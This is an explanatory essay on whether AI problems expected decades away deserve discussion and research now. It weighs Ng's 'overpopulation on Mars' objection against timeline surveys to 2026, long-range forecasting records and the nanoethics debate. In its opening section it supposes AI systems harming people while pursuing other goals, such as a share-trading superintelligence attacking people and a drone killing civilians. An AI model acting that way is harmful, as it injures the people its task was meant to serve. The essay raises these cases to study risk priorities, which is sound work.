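# Does timing change how much research effort an AI problem deserves? Near-term and fifty-year problems compared

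## What are the two positions?

Some of the problems raised by artificial intelligence (AI) already exist. Software automates race and gender bias, and robots injure people in hospitals, factories and cars. Other problems depend on machines that nobody has built. In polls going back to the 1970s, many AI researchers estimated that the most consequential of those machines were decades away, often fifty years or more. Researchers, funders and governments have to decide how much of their money and attention, if any, should go to the later problems.

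The best known of the later problems is superintelligence, meaning a computer smarter than humans across a wide range of mental work. By 2016 people arguing about it had split into two camps, which Baum (2016) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One camp granted that such machines might be decades or centuries away, but thought the possible catastrophe so large that people should act now. The other called the fear speculative and premature and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum thought the choice unnecessary, because both kinds of AI could do harm while pursuing some other goal, and researchers could study that problem once for both. For example, a drone built to kill terrorists might also kill civilians,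 and a superintelligence built to trade shares might attack people.

People who would rather leave distant AI problems alone can make two arguments. According to the evaluability objection, people should not discuss problems that are decades away, because nobody can evaluate them. On the near-horizon view, people may discuss these problems but should put more effort into nearer ones. A person can hold either position without the other.

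### Terms

To illustrate all the terms, suppose a couple learn that the council plans to build a road beside their garden, and they want a hedge tall enough to hide it.

The *horizon* is the number of years until people expect the problem to arrive. If the couple expect the road in ten years, their horizon is ten years. The *lead time* is the number of years they need to find a solution and put it into use. If they need a year to choose and plant the hedge and it takes six more to grow, their lead time is seven years. The council has not fixed a date, though, so the couple can only estimate the chances of the road arriving by different dates, perhaps 10% within four years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty-five. In AI, a *timeline* is a probability distribution of this kind over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability.

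The words "stated level" matter because two people can agree about everything and still quote dates years apart if they have different end points in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such end points, including the first system with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

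*Marginal effort* is one extra unit of work or money, added to what people will spend anyway. For the couple, it is one more Saturday of digging beyond those they have already planned. *Diminishing returns* set in when each extra unit achieves less than the one before. The first Saturday gets the plants into the ground, while the fifth makes the row slightly straighter.

### Talk, research and costly action

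Arguments about timing often lump together activities with very different burdens. Talking about a problem takes some time and some space in print. Cheap research costs a few people's salaries. Actions such as passing a law, cancelling a product or halting a line of development impose losses on people who may not agree that the problem exists.

Researchers disagree about each position. In a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (short for "unfriendly AI"), a commenter reported that Yann LeCun, a leading figure in machine learning, thought human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about its risks but not act on them yet.

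Viktoriya Krakovna, who wanted more safety research, addressed the complaint that superintelligence distracts from real problems in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018). She asked what the two kinds of work were competing for, and the only competition she saw was for media attention. Most coverage of superintelligence had been alarmist, and she would have been glad to see the press drop the subject altogether. She did not think the two competed for money, since the donors behind long-term safety research would have been unlikely to fund work with no bearing on advanced systems. She also saw little competition for talent, because very few researchers had moved across. On her account, the complaint had some force against press coverage but very little against research.

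### The evaluability objection

The best-known version of the thought behind this objection comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that the problem might be pressing in hundreds of years, when people could be dying of pollution in Martian colonies, but thought that working on it today would achieve nothing. Evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and "I don't know how to productively work on that".

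When an interviewer pressed Ng on a forty-year horizon, he gave no date but said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed to translation software, which had processed far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He has used the Mars comparison more than once, adding in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) wrote up, he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious issue, job losses.

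Set out in full, the evaluability objection runs:

1. People can usefully discuss a problem only if somebody can evaluate it, that is, estimate how likely it is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it.
2. Nobody can evaluate an AI problem that is decades away, because the systems that would cause it do not exist and may work on principles that nobody has found.
3. Useless discussion still has a cost, since it draws attention away from problems that people can evaluate.
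4. Therefore people should not discuss AI problems that are decades away.

Ng's 2015 remarks support premise 2, and his 2017 complaint supports premise 3, but he did not assert the conclusion. He was explaining why he did not work on the problem, and one participant in the forum thread defended him on that ground, saying he just wanted to get work done. The objection extends his point to talking about the problem as well.

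Anyone who accepts this argument would keep fifty-year problems out of conferences, journals and parliamentary hearings. Research and legislation on these problems would also stop, since nobody can plan either without discussing its purpose. Work on present-day systems could continue, including work that later turns out to help with a distant problem, as long as its value today is reason enough to do it. The ban on discussing a problem would end once the problem is close enough for somebody to evaluate, because premise 2 would no longer apply.

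### The near-horizon view

People more often assume this view than argue for it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came close to it in January 2016, a month after OpenAI was founded. In *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, it reasoned that a well-funded new laboratory would probably bring human-level AI closer and also draw more investment into safety research. Either way, it concluded, "action is more urgent than before".

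As an argument, the near-horizon view has these steps:

1. People have less effort to give than the world's problems could absorb, so effort spent on one problem is effort withheld from another.
2. Marginal effort achieves more on a near problem than on a distant one, because people know more about the near problem and have less time left in which to solve it.
3. No other feature of a problem, such as its size or its lead time, should override that difference.
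4. Therefore the horizon should decide how hard people pursue a problem: the nearer it is, the more aggressively.

Premise 3 makes the view strict. Without it, nearness is one consideration among several. 80,000 Hours treated it that way in its article, giving equal weight to the size of the stakes and to the mere possibility that human-level AI would arrive early. It quoted the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, whose 70% confidence interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years away, and compared the situation to a 10% chance of aliens landing within twenty years.

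Someone who holds the near-horizon view can discuss a problem at any distance and support some inexpensive research on it, but must give a fifty-year problem lower priority than a five-year one. This is true even if the five-year problem has a lead time of two years and the fifty-year problem a lead time of forty-five, because on this view only the horizon counts. The ranking also has to change whenever the forecasts do, so anyone who holds the view needs an up-to-date timeline. For example, a problem that moves from 2050 to 2030 should move up the ranking at once.

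### Where "fifty years" came from

The dates that people quoted in the arguments of 2015 and 2016 came largely from one survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 replies. The survey asked by what year respondents would give "high-level machine intelligence" a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

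The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 50% mark, the medians of the four groups ran from 2040 to 2050, and people repeated that range after a short version of the paper appeared in 2014. Individual answers varied widely. The mean for the 50% mark was 2081 because some respondents chose very distant years, and about one in six chose "never" for the 90% mark.

In 2013, the years 2040 to 2050 were only 27 to 37 years away. The longer figure is for superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Respondents gave a median 75% chance that it would follow within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. Adding thirty years puts superintelligence at 2070 to 2080, roughly sixty years after 2013.

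Fifty years was also the largest number offered as an answer in earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which "more than 50 years" was the most popular of five answers for when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

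### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In later surveys, the predicted date first moved further away and then closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. It also cautions that such surveys may over-represent people optimistic about the field, and that wording changes the answers drastically. When the question in the 2023 survey was about the full automation of labour, the median answer was more than 69 years later, in the next century.

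The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the most recent large panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even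 odds between those years.

People close to AI safety expect advanced AI much sooner. In one such group, mostly junior AI professionals, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). The shortest timelines date from November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They called for a costly pause across the whole industry.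 Mowshowitz thinks they have shortened their timelines too much and puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Even-odds year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 38 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 24 |
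| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 1 |

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This requires more skill than the panel's definition of AGI, yet they expect it decades sooner. The panel answered before METR's estimate came out. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasts from the previous eighteen months had underestimated the pace of progress.

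Some problems are still decades away, according to the surveys. One is how to treat AI systems that have experiences of their own. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave such systems a 50% chance of existing by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, although that version of the question did not let them answer "never". Respondents to the 2023 survey expected full automation of labour, the extreme case of the job losses that Ng thought the bigger worry, to come later than high-level machine intelligence. By the same rough calculation as before, the median expert on the institute's panel leaves about a 40% chance that AGI itself comes after 2065 or not at all this century.

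## Can an AI problem fifty years away be evaluated?

The evaluability objection depends on its second premise, that nobody can evaluate an AI problem that is decades away. To evaluate a future problem can mean answering any of four questions:

1. Will the problem arise at all?
2. When will it arise?
3. What form will it take?
4. Would a proposed solution work?

People can often answer one of these questions and not the others. The United States will hold a presidential election in November 2076, fifty years from now, but nobody knows who will stand or what the candidates will argue about. Physicists can describe what a nuclear bomb would do to a city, but they cannot say whether anyone will drop one. A fire engineer can check that a sprinkler works without knowing whether or when the building will catch fire.

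People can also know that something will probably happen without knowing when. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of houses on a hillside. Engineers cannot predict exactly when a house will slide down, but they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the steepness of the hill, the depth of the foundations, the type of soil and the severity of storms. Small risks add up over time. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

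1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening within fifty years and a 63% chance within a hundred. Someone who accepted those figures would think the event more likely than not to happen within a century, but would have almost no idea in which decade.

### Old forecasts are hard to learn from

Checking old forecasts is one way to find out how well people answer such questions. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that relied on long-range forecasts of its own. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned very little from forecasts of ten years or more.

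Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. A 1980 forecast was easier to check because it gave a number, a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, that anyone can compare with the real figure.

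Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence as a number. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each but a bad one if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser could seldom tell how hard the questions had been, either, because nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted. As far as he could find, even the best-known studies had never included a later check of their forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to take much care. He also had trouble learning from a new study he commissioned of at least 400 old forecasts.

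The thin forecasting record is weak support for the evaluability objection, because it leaves open whether people can forecast decades ahead. People sometimes cite earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to show that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance within five years, but Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues say the earlier work contained no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years.

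### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

Tetlock had also asked forecasters some longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score their answers. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular national borders would change. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

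Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year questions on which the change happened | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
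| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Extra error for each further year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the non-experts, and also beat a benchmark that used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The border experts beat their benchmark too, but did no better than non-experts. Errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear questions as the forecasts looked further ahead.

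Forecasters' accuracy depended more on the subject than on how many years ahead they were forecasting. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how reliably they gave higher probabilities to changes that happened than to changes that did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, experts scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders only five years ahead, the score was 0.86.

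None of these forecasts ran for fifty years. If error kept growing in a straight line, non-experts' scores at fifty years would be about 0.13 for nuclear weapons and 0.28 for borders, and the borders score would be worse than the score from answering 50% every time. This estimate is crude because error may not grow in a straight line. In 1997 Tetlock asked for the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, but nobody can fully score those answers until 2047 and 2097.

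Tetlock and colleagues list most of the study's other weaknesses. The samples were small, and most participants rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They acknowledge that some comparisons were easy, such as whether Pakistan or Ireland was more likely to build a nuclear bomb.

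*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an online essay about a different forecasting tournament, is more sceptical. It argues that a long-range forecast depends on so many intermediate events that the answers "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. This claim is hard to reconcile with the nuclear results, but it could still be true of subjects on which experts have no advantage.

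### Decades of climate projections

Climate scientists have made long-range forecasts since the 1970s, and researchers can test them against later temperatures. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measured temperatures from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

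A temperature projection contains two forecasts. The physical forecast is how much the planet will warm when its forcing increases. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, measured in watts per square metre. The human forecast is how much of those gases people will emit, which depends on population, technology and economic growth. A climate model with perfect physics will still give the wrong temperature if people emit more than its makers assumed.

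To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

For example, if forcing rises by 2 watts and the temperature by 1 degree, the implied warming is 1.85 degrees. They then compared each projection's result with the same calculation from real measurements, and this time 14 of the 17 projections passed.

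Projections that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 show the difference. They ran one model with high, middle and low emissions. The high and middle versions projected too much warming over time, but both were consistent with observations once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for the actual forcing. The error came from the assumptions about forcing, since the model's physics was about right.

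Some of the oldest models were accurate partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made their simulated warming too fast. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors roughly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, still concluded that the results should increase confidence that today's models are right "for mostly the right reasons".

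Knowing the mechanism behind a problem helps because people can test the mechanism long before the forecast date. For example, scientists could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat well before 2017. A mechanism also allows conditional forecasts. Modellers could calculate the warming for several levels of emissions without knowing which level people would choose. They could predict the form of the problem well, but its timing less well.

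Something similar may explain Tetlock's results. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them take years to build. An expert can look for those plants, whereas no particular equipment has to be built before a border changes. Tetlock and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How AI forecasts have done

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics of carbon dioxide that climate forecasters use. They mostly rely on trends, such as the steady rise of test scores as companies use more computing power. Extending a trend can work well, but the trend alone gives no reason why it should continue.

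Todd had this difficulty with his own forecasts, which he scored in October 2026 alongside those of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. The table gives some of the forecasts he collected.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
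|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
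| Effect on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, almost thirty years before the median date.

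Forecasts made much later were not much better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields keep underestimating how fast AI will progress.

Other people have expected AI to advance faster than it has. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, had AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

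Some well-known public predictions have also given dates that were too early. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions, four of them as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its results do not show how accurate forecasters are in general.

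Forecasts of what form AI would take have done better than forecasts of dates and speeds, at least for the technology itself. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a description of the next five years. Nardo (2026) reviewed it in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while working on a problem and would later carry out tasks as agents. He was mostly wrong in predicting a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks. Nardo concludes that forecasters are much better at predicting what AI can do than how politics and culture will respond.

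The climate projections showed the same division, as scientists were better at physics than at guessing emissions. This matters for distant AI problems because most have a technical part and a human part. Mass unemployment, for instance, would depend on what machines can do, but also on what employers buy and what governments allow.

Nearly all these forecasts covered five years or less, but one fifty-year forecast about AI can now be checked. The most popular answer in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, "more than 50 years", was right, since no machine had matched adult human intelligence by 2022. But the answer was very loose, because it set no upper limit on how long machines would take.

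### Christiano and Hanson on the end of human work

In an interview with 80,000 Hours first released in October 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within twenty. He said he felt very uncertain and had not done the kind of analysis that other people should defer to.

When someone quoted the figures in a 2019 forum thread, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, the economist Robin Hanson called them "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century. If that trend continued, AI able to do everything people do was a long way off, and only a huge and unprecedented jump could bring it so soon. He was also wary of experts who said otherwise, since most people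 who work in a field call for more money for it.

Nobody can score the disagreement yet, because Christiano's ten-year forecast runs to October 2028 and his twenty-year forecast to October 2038. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 15% was a sensible number. If people still have jobs in late 2028, Christiano will get an excellent Brier score of about 0.02, and anyone who said 1% will do only slightly better. If human labour is obsolete by then, Christiano will score 0.72 and the 1% forecaster 0.98. Hanson gave no number, so only the bet he offered can be scored.

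People can already compare Hanson's reasoning with events, though. So far, he has been right that employment would change slowly. But he also used employment to judge how near human-level AI was, and AI's abilities have grown far faster than its effect on jobs. If that continues, employment will be a poor guide to how close human-level AI is.

Christiano's figures also look less extreme than they did. The expert panel the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and Lifland and colleagues expect most of the important steps much sooner, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the full automation of labour in the next century. Christiano's own estimates have changed very little. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, although he may not have been forecasting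 exactly the same event.

### Does the objection undermine itself?

Anyone who calls a problem "fifty years away" has already answered one of the four questions, the one about when it will arise. This is a difficulty for the evaluability objection, which says people should stop discussing distant AI problems because nobody can evaluate them at all. To know which problems to stop discussing, people have to estimate when each will arise, and that estimate is already a partial evaluation.

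People have often been badly wrong about dates in AI, which makes distant problems even harder to evaluate. Suppose the organisers of a mathematics conference had read the December 2024 survey and decided not to discuss what would happen when AI could solve the field's great problems, because that was thirty years off. They would have had only 21 months to reconsider before AI could solve them.

The best reply is that people can know roughly when a technology will arrive without knowing what form it will take. In 1900 a sensible person could have said that nobody would reach the Moon within twenty years, while having no idea what a Moon rocket would look like. Someone defending the objection doesn't need an exact date either, only good reason to think that the problem is not close. Hanson took much the same position in the thread, writing that AGI "isn't remotely close" and that people could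 do lots of useful work once they saw "the actual form of relevant systems".

This reply removes the contradiction but narrows the second premise to the claim that nobody can tell what form a distant AI problem will take or whether a proposed solution would work. The defender still needs to be right that the problem is not close, and the researchers who answered "2054" were wrong about that. Judgements that a change is not close have held up better for employment and economic output, so the reply is stronger for problems that depend on the whole economy changing than for problems that depend only on what a machine can do.

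People can also know part of a problem's form in advance. Kokotajlo correctly predicted much of the technology of 2026 five years ahead, and climate modellers in the 1970s knew roughly what warming would look like decades later. Early work is less valuable when people know less about the problem, a loss the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, but it can still have some value. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust probabilities for AI catastrophe, partly because there are no past cases to count. But people may still be able to describe how a catastrophe could happen, even if they cannot estimate its probability.

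How much the form matters depends on the problem. An engineer cannot repair a fault in a machine without knowing how the machine works, but people can discuss whether it would be wrong to make a machine suffer before anyone knows how to build one that could. The narrower premise is therefore true of only some distant problems, and to find out which, people have to discuss each one in enough detail to see what a solution would depend on.

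But Hanson also said in the same thread that a few people should work now on any problem that will eventually need work, so that somebody is tracking it and can tell everyone else if it seems to be getting close.

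## Should a problem that cannot be evaluated go undiscussed?

Even if nobody can tell how likely a distant AI problem is, what form it will take or whether a proposed solution would work, it does not follow that people should stop discussing it. The evaluability objection needs two more premises: that discussing such a problem is useless, and that useless discussion draws attention away from better subjects. Philosophers argued over both in the 2000s, when the distant technology in question was nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms.

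### Nordmann's complaint

King, Whitaker and Jones write in *Speculative Ethics* that Eric Drexler's 1986 book made nanotechnology famous and described tiny machines that copied themselves until they had turned the world into "grey goo". They add that the most fruitful research that followed produced very small particles for circuits, textiles and cosmetics, but grey goo still dominated the public's idea of the field. Drexler later complained that the old fear was getting in the way of research.

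By then ethicists were also debating whether nanotechnology would make people immortal or join their minds to machines. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that they were wasting their time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody describes a technology that might be possible one day, such as a treatment that stops ageing.
2. The same person points out a moral question that the technology would raise, such as whether withholding the treatment would be murder.
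3. People begin to treat the question as urgent, although nobody has shown that the technology is coming.
4. Moral attention is scarce, so the attention they give this question is lost to technologies that already exist.
5. Therefore ethicists should not treat speculative technologies as if they raised moral problems today.

Nordmann calls step 3 "foreshortening the conditional", because the "if" drops out. He accepts that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. He objects to the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can stop ageing becomes an accomplice to murder.

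One of Nordmann's examples is a device that let paralysed patients spell out words on a computer by concentrating. In 2002 patients could send 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that controlling a device by concentrating was not a step towards transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. Doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to change patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch, and he thought ethicists should be studying this instead.

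Nordmann also complained that speculation reversed the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas sceptics about a far-off technology have to explain why they are not preparing for it. His example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was asking people to take something seriously merely because they could not rule it out.

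Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen. But Bostrom's request looks reasonable now, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Nordmann had treated human-level AI much as he treated immortality. An ethicist who followed his advice in 2007 would have needed a better way than his to tell which futures were incredible.

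He accepted some discussion of far-fetched technologies, although he could sound as if he wanted none. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting near Edinburgh, reports that he opened by saying he was not really in favour of studying the ethics of human enhancement at all. In his paper, he lets people use far-fetched technologies as thought experiments to find out what they value, as long as they do not present the results as foresight. He also wants them to ask how credible a promised technology is and why anyone should want it.

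Nordmann and Rip (2009) developed this second idea in *Mind the gap revisited*. They thought that ethics had run ahead of the science of nanotechnology, although other writers had warned that it was falling behind. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, they wanted a "reality check" on scientists' promises before any ethical debate began. But checking a promise about a future technology requires discussing that technology, so Nordmann's advice changes what people should discuss first and gives little support to a ban on discussion.

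### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, summarise her main argument in this way:

1. Some speculative possibilities may turn out to be very harmful or very good.
2. People ought to find out which are which, so that they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and this takes ethical analysis.
3. Therefore people ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

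She thinks ethicists who wait for problems to arise leave scientists to choose their direction without moral guidance, and can then only help deal with the consequences.

King and colleagues accept the first step, but say that the word "some" causes a problem later. They argue that to find out which remote possibilities deserve attention, ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate every one, and there are infinitely many. This objection seems too strong. A nurse in a busy emergency department does not examine every patient fully to decide who needs a full examination. Similarly, ethicists can dismiss many possibilities after a minute's thought and spend longer on the few that remain.

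Roache gives the example of a child trapped in a cave. A rescue team will probably not find the child alive, but most people would be horrified if it did not try. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are trapped in different caves and there are too few rescuers. It then makes sense to go first to the caves where rescue is most likely to succeed. King and colleagues think ethicists should choose among problems the same way.

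Their version works because every cave holds one child. Suppose one cave holds a hundred children, and rescuers have a 5% chance of saving them all. Going there saves five children on average, while going to a cave with one child and a 90% chance of success saves 0.9. Distant AI problems may be like the larger cave, so a low chance of success does not alone determine how much attention they deserve.

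The evaluability objection describes a harder case, in which the rescuers know neither the number of children nor the chance of saving them, so they cannot calculate how many they should expect to save. That would be a good reason to send one person into the cave to look, but not the whole team.

Roache also mentioned a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that some people took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. They add that if any chance of catastrophe justified a ban, chemists could never make a new compound, because it might destroy the ozone layer. This is a strong argument against banning something because of a speculative danger, but a much weaker one against discussing the danger, since physicists can keep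 a collider running while they examine whether it might make a black hole.

The two sides hold similar positions. Roache accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. King and colleagues accept that people would be right to prepare for bacteria that resist every antibiotic, even if the work brought no benefit today. They want ethicists to prefer current and imminent problems when other things are equal, and to weigh speculative problems against them rather than exclude them.

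### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known version of the argument about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They do not try to predict what might come after that. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

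They also think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds because the rules and the cards are known. Nobody has a set of similar past cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

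Differences that large matter because policymakers often multiply the probability of a harm by its size. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 10% chance of it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. A policymaker who cannot choose between those probabilities does not know whether the danger is comparable to a world war or to a bad year for malaria.

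Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend that governments make reducing the uncertainty a major goal and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explained why they prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

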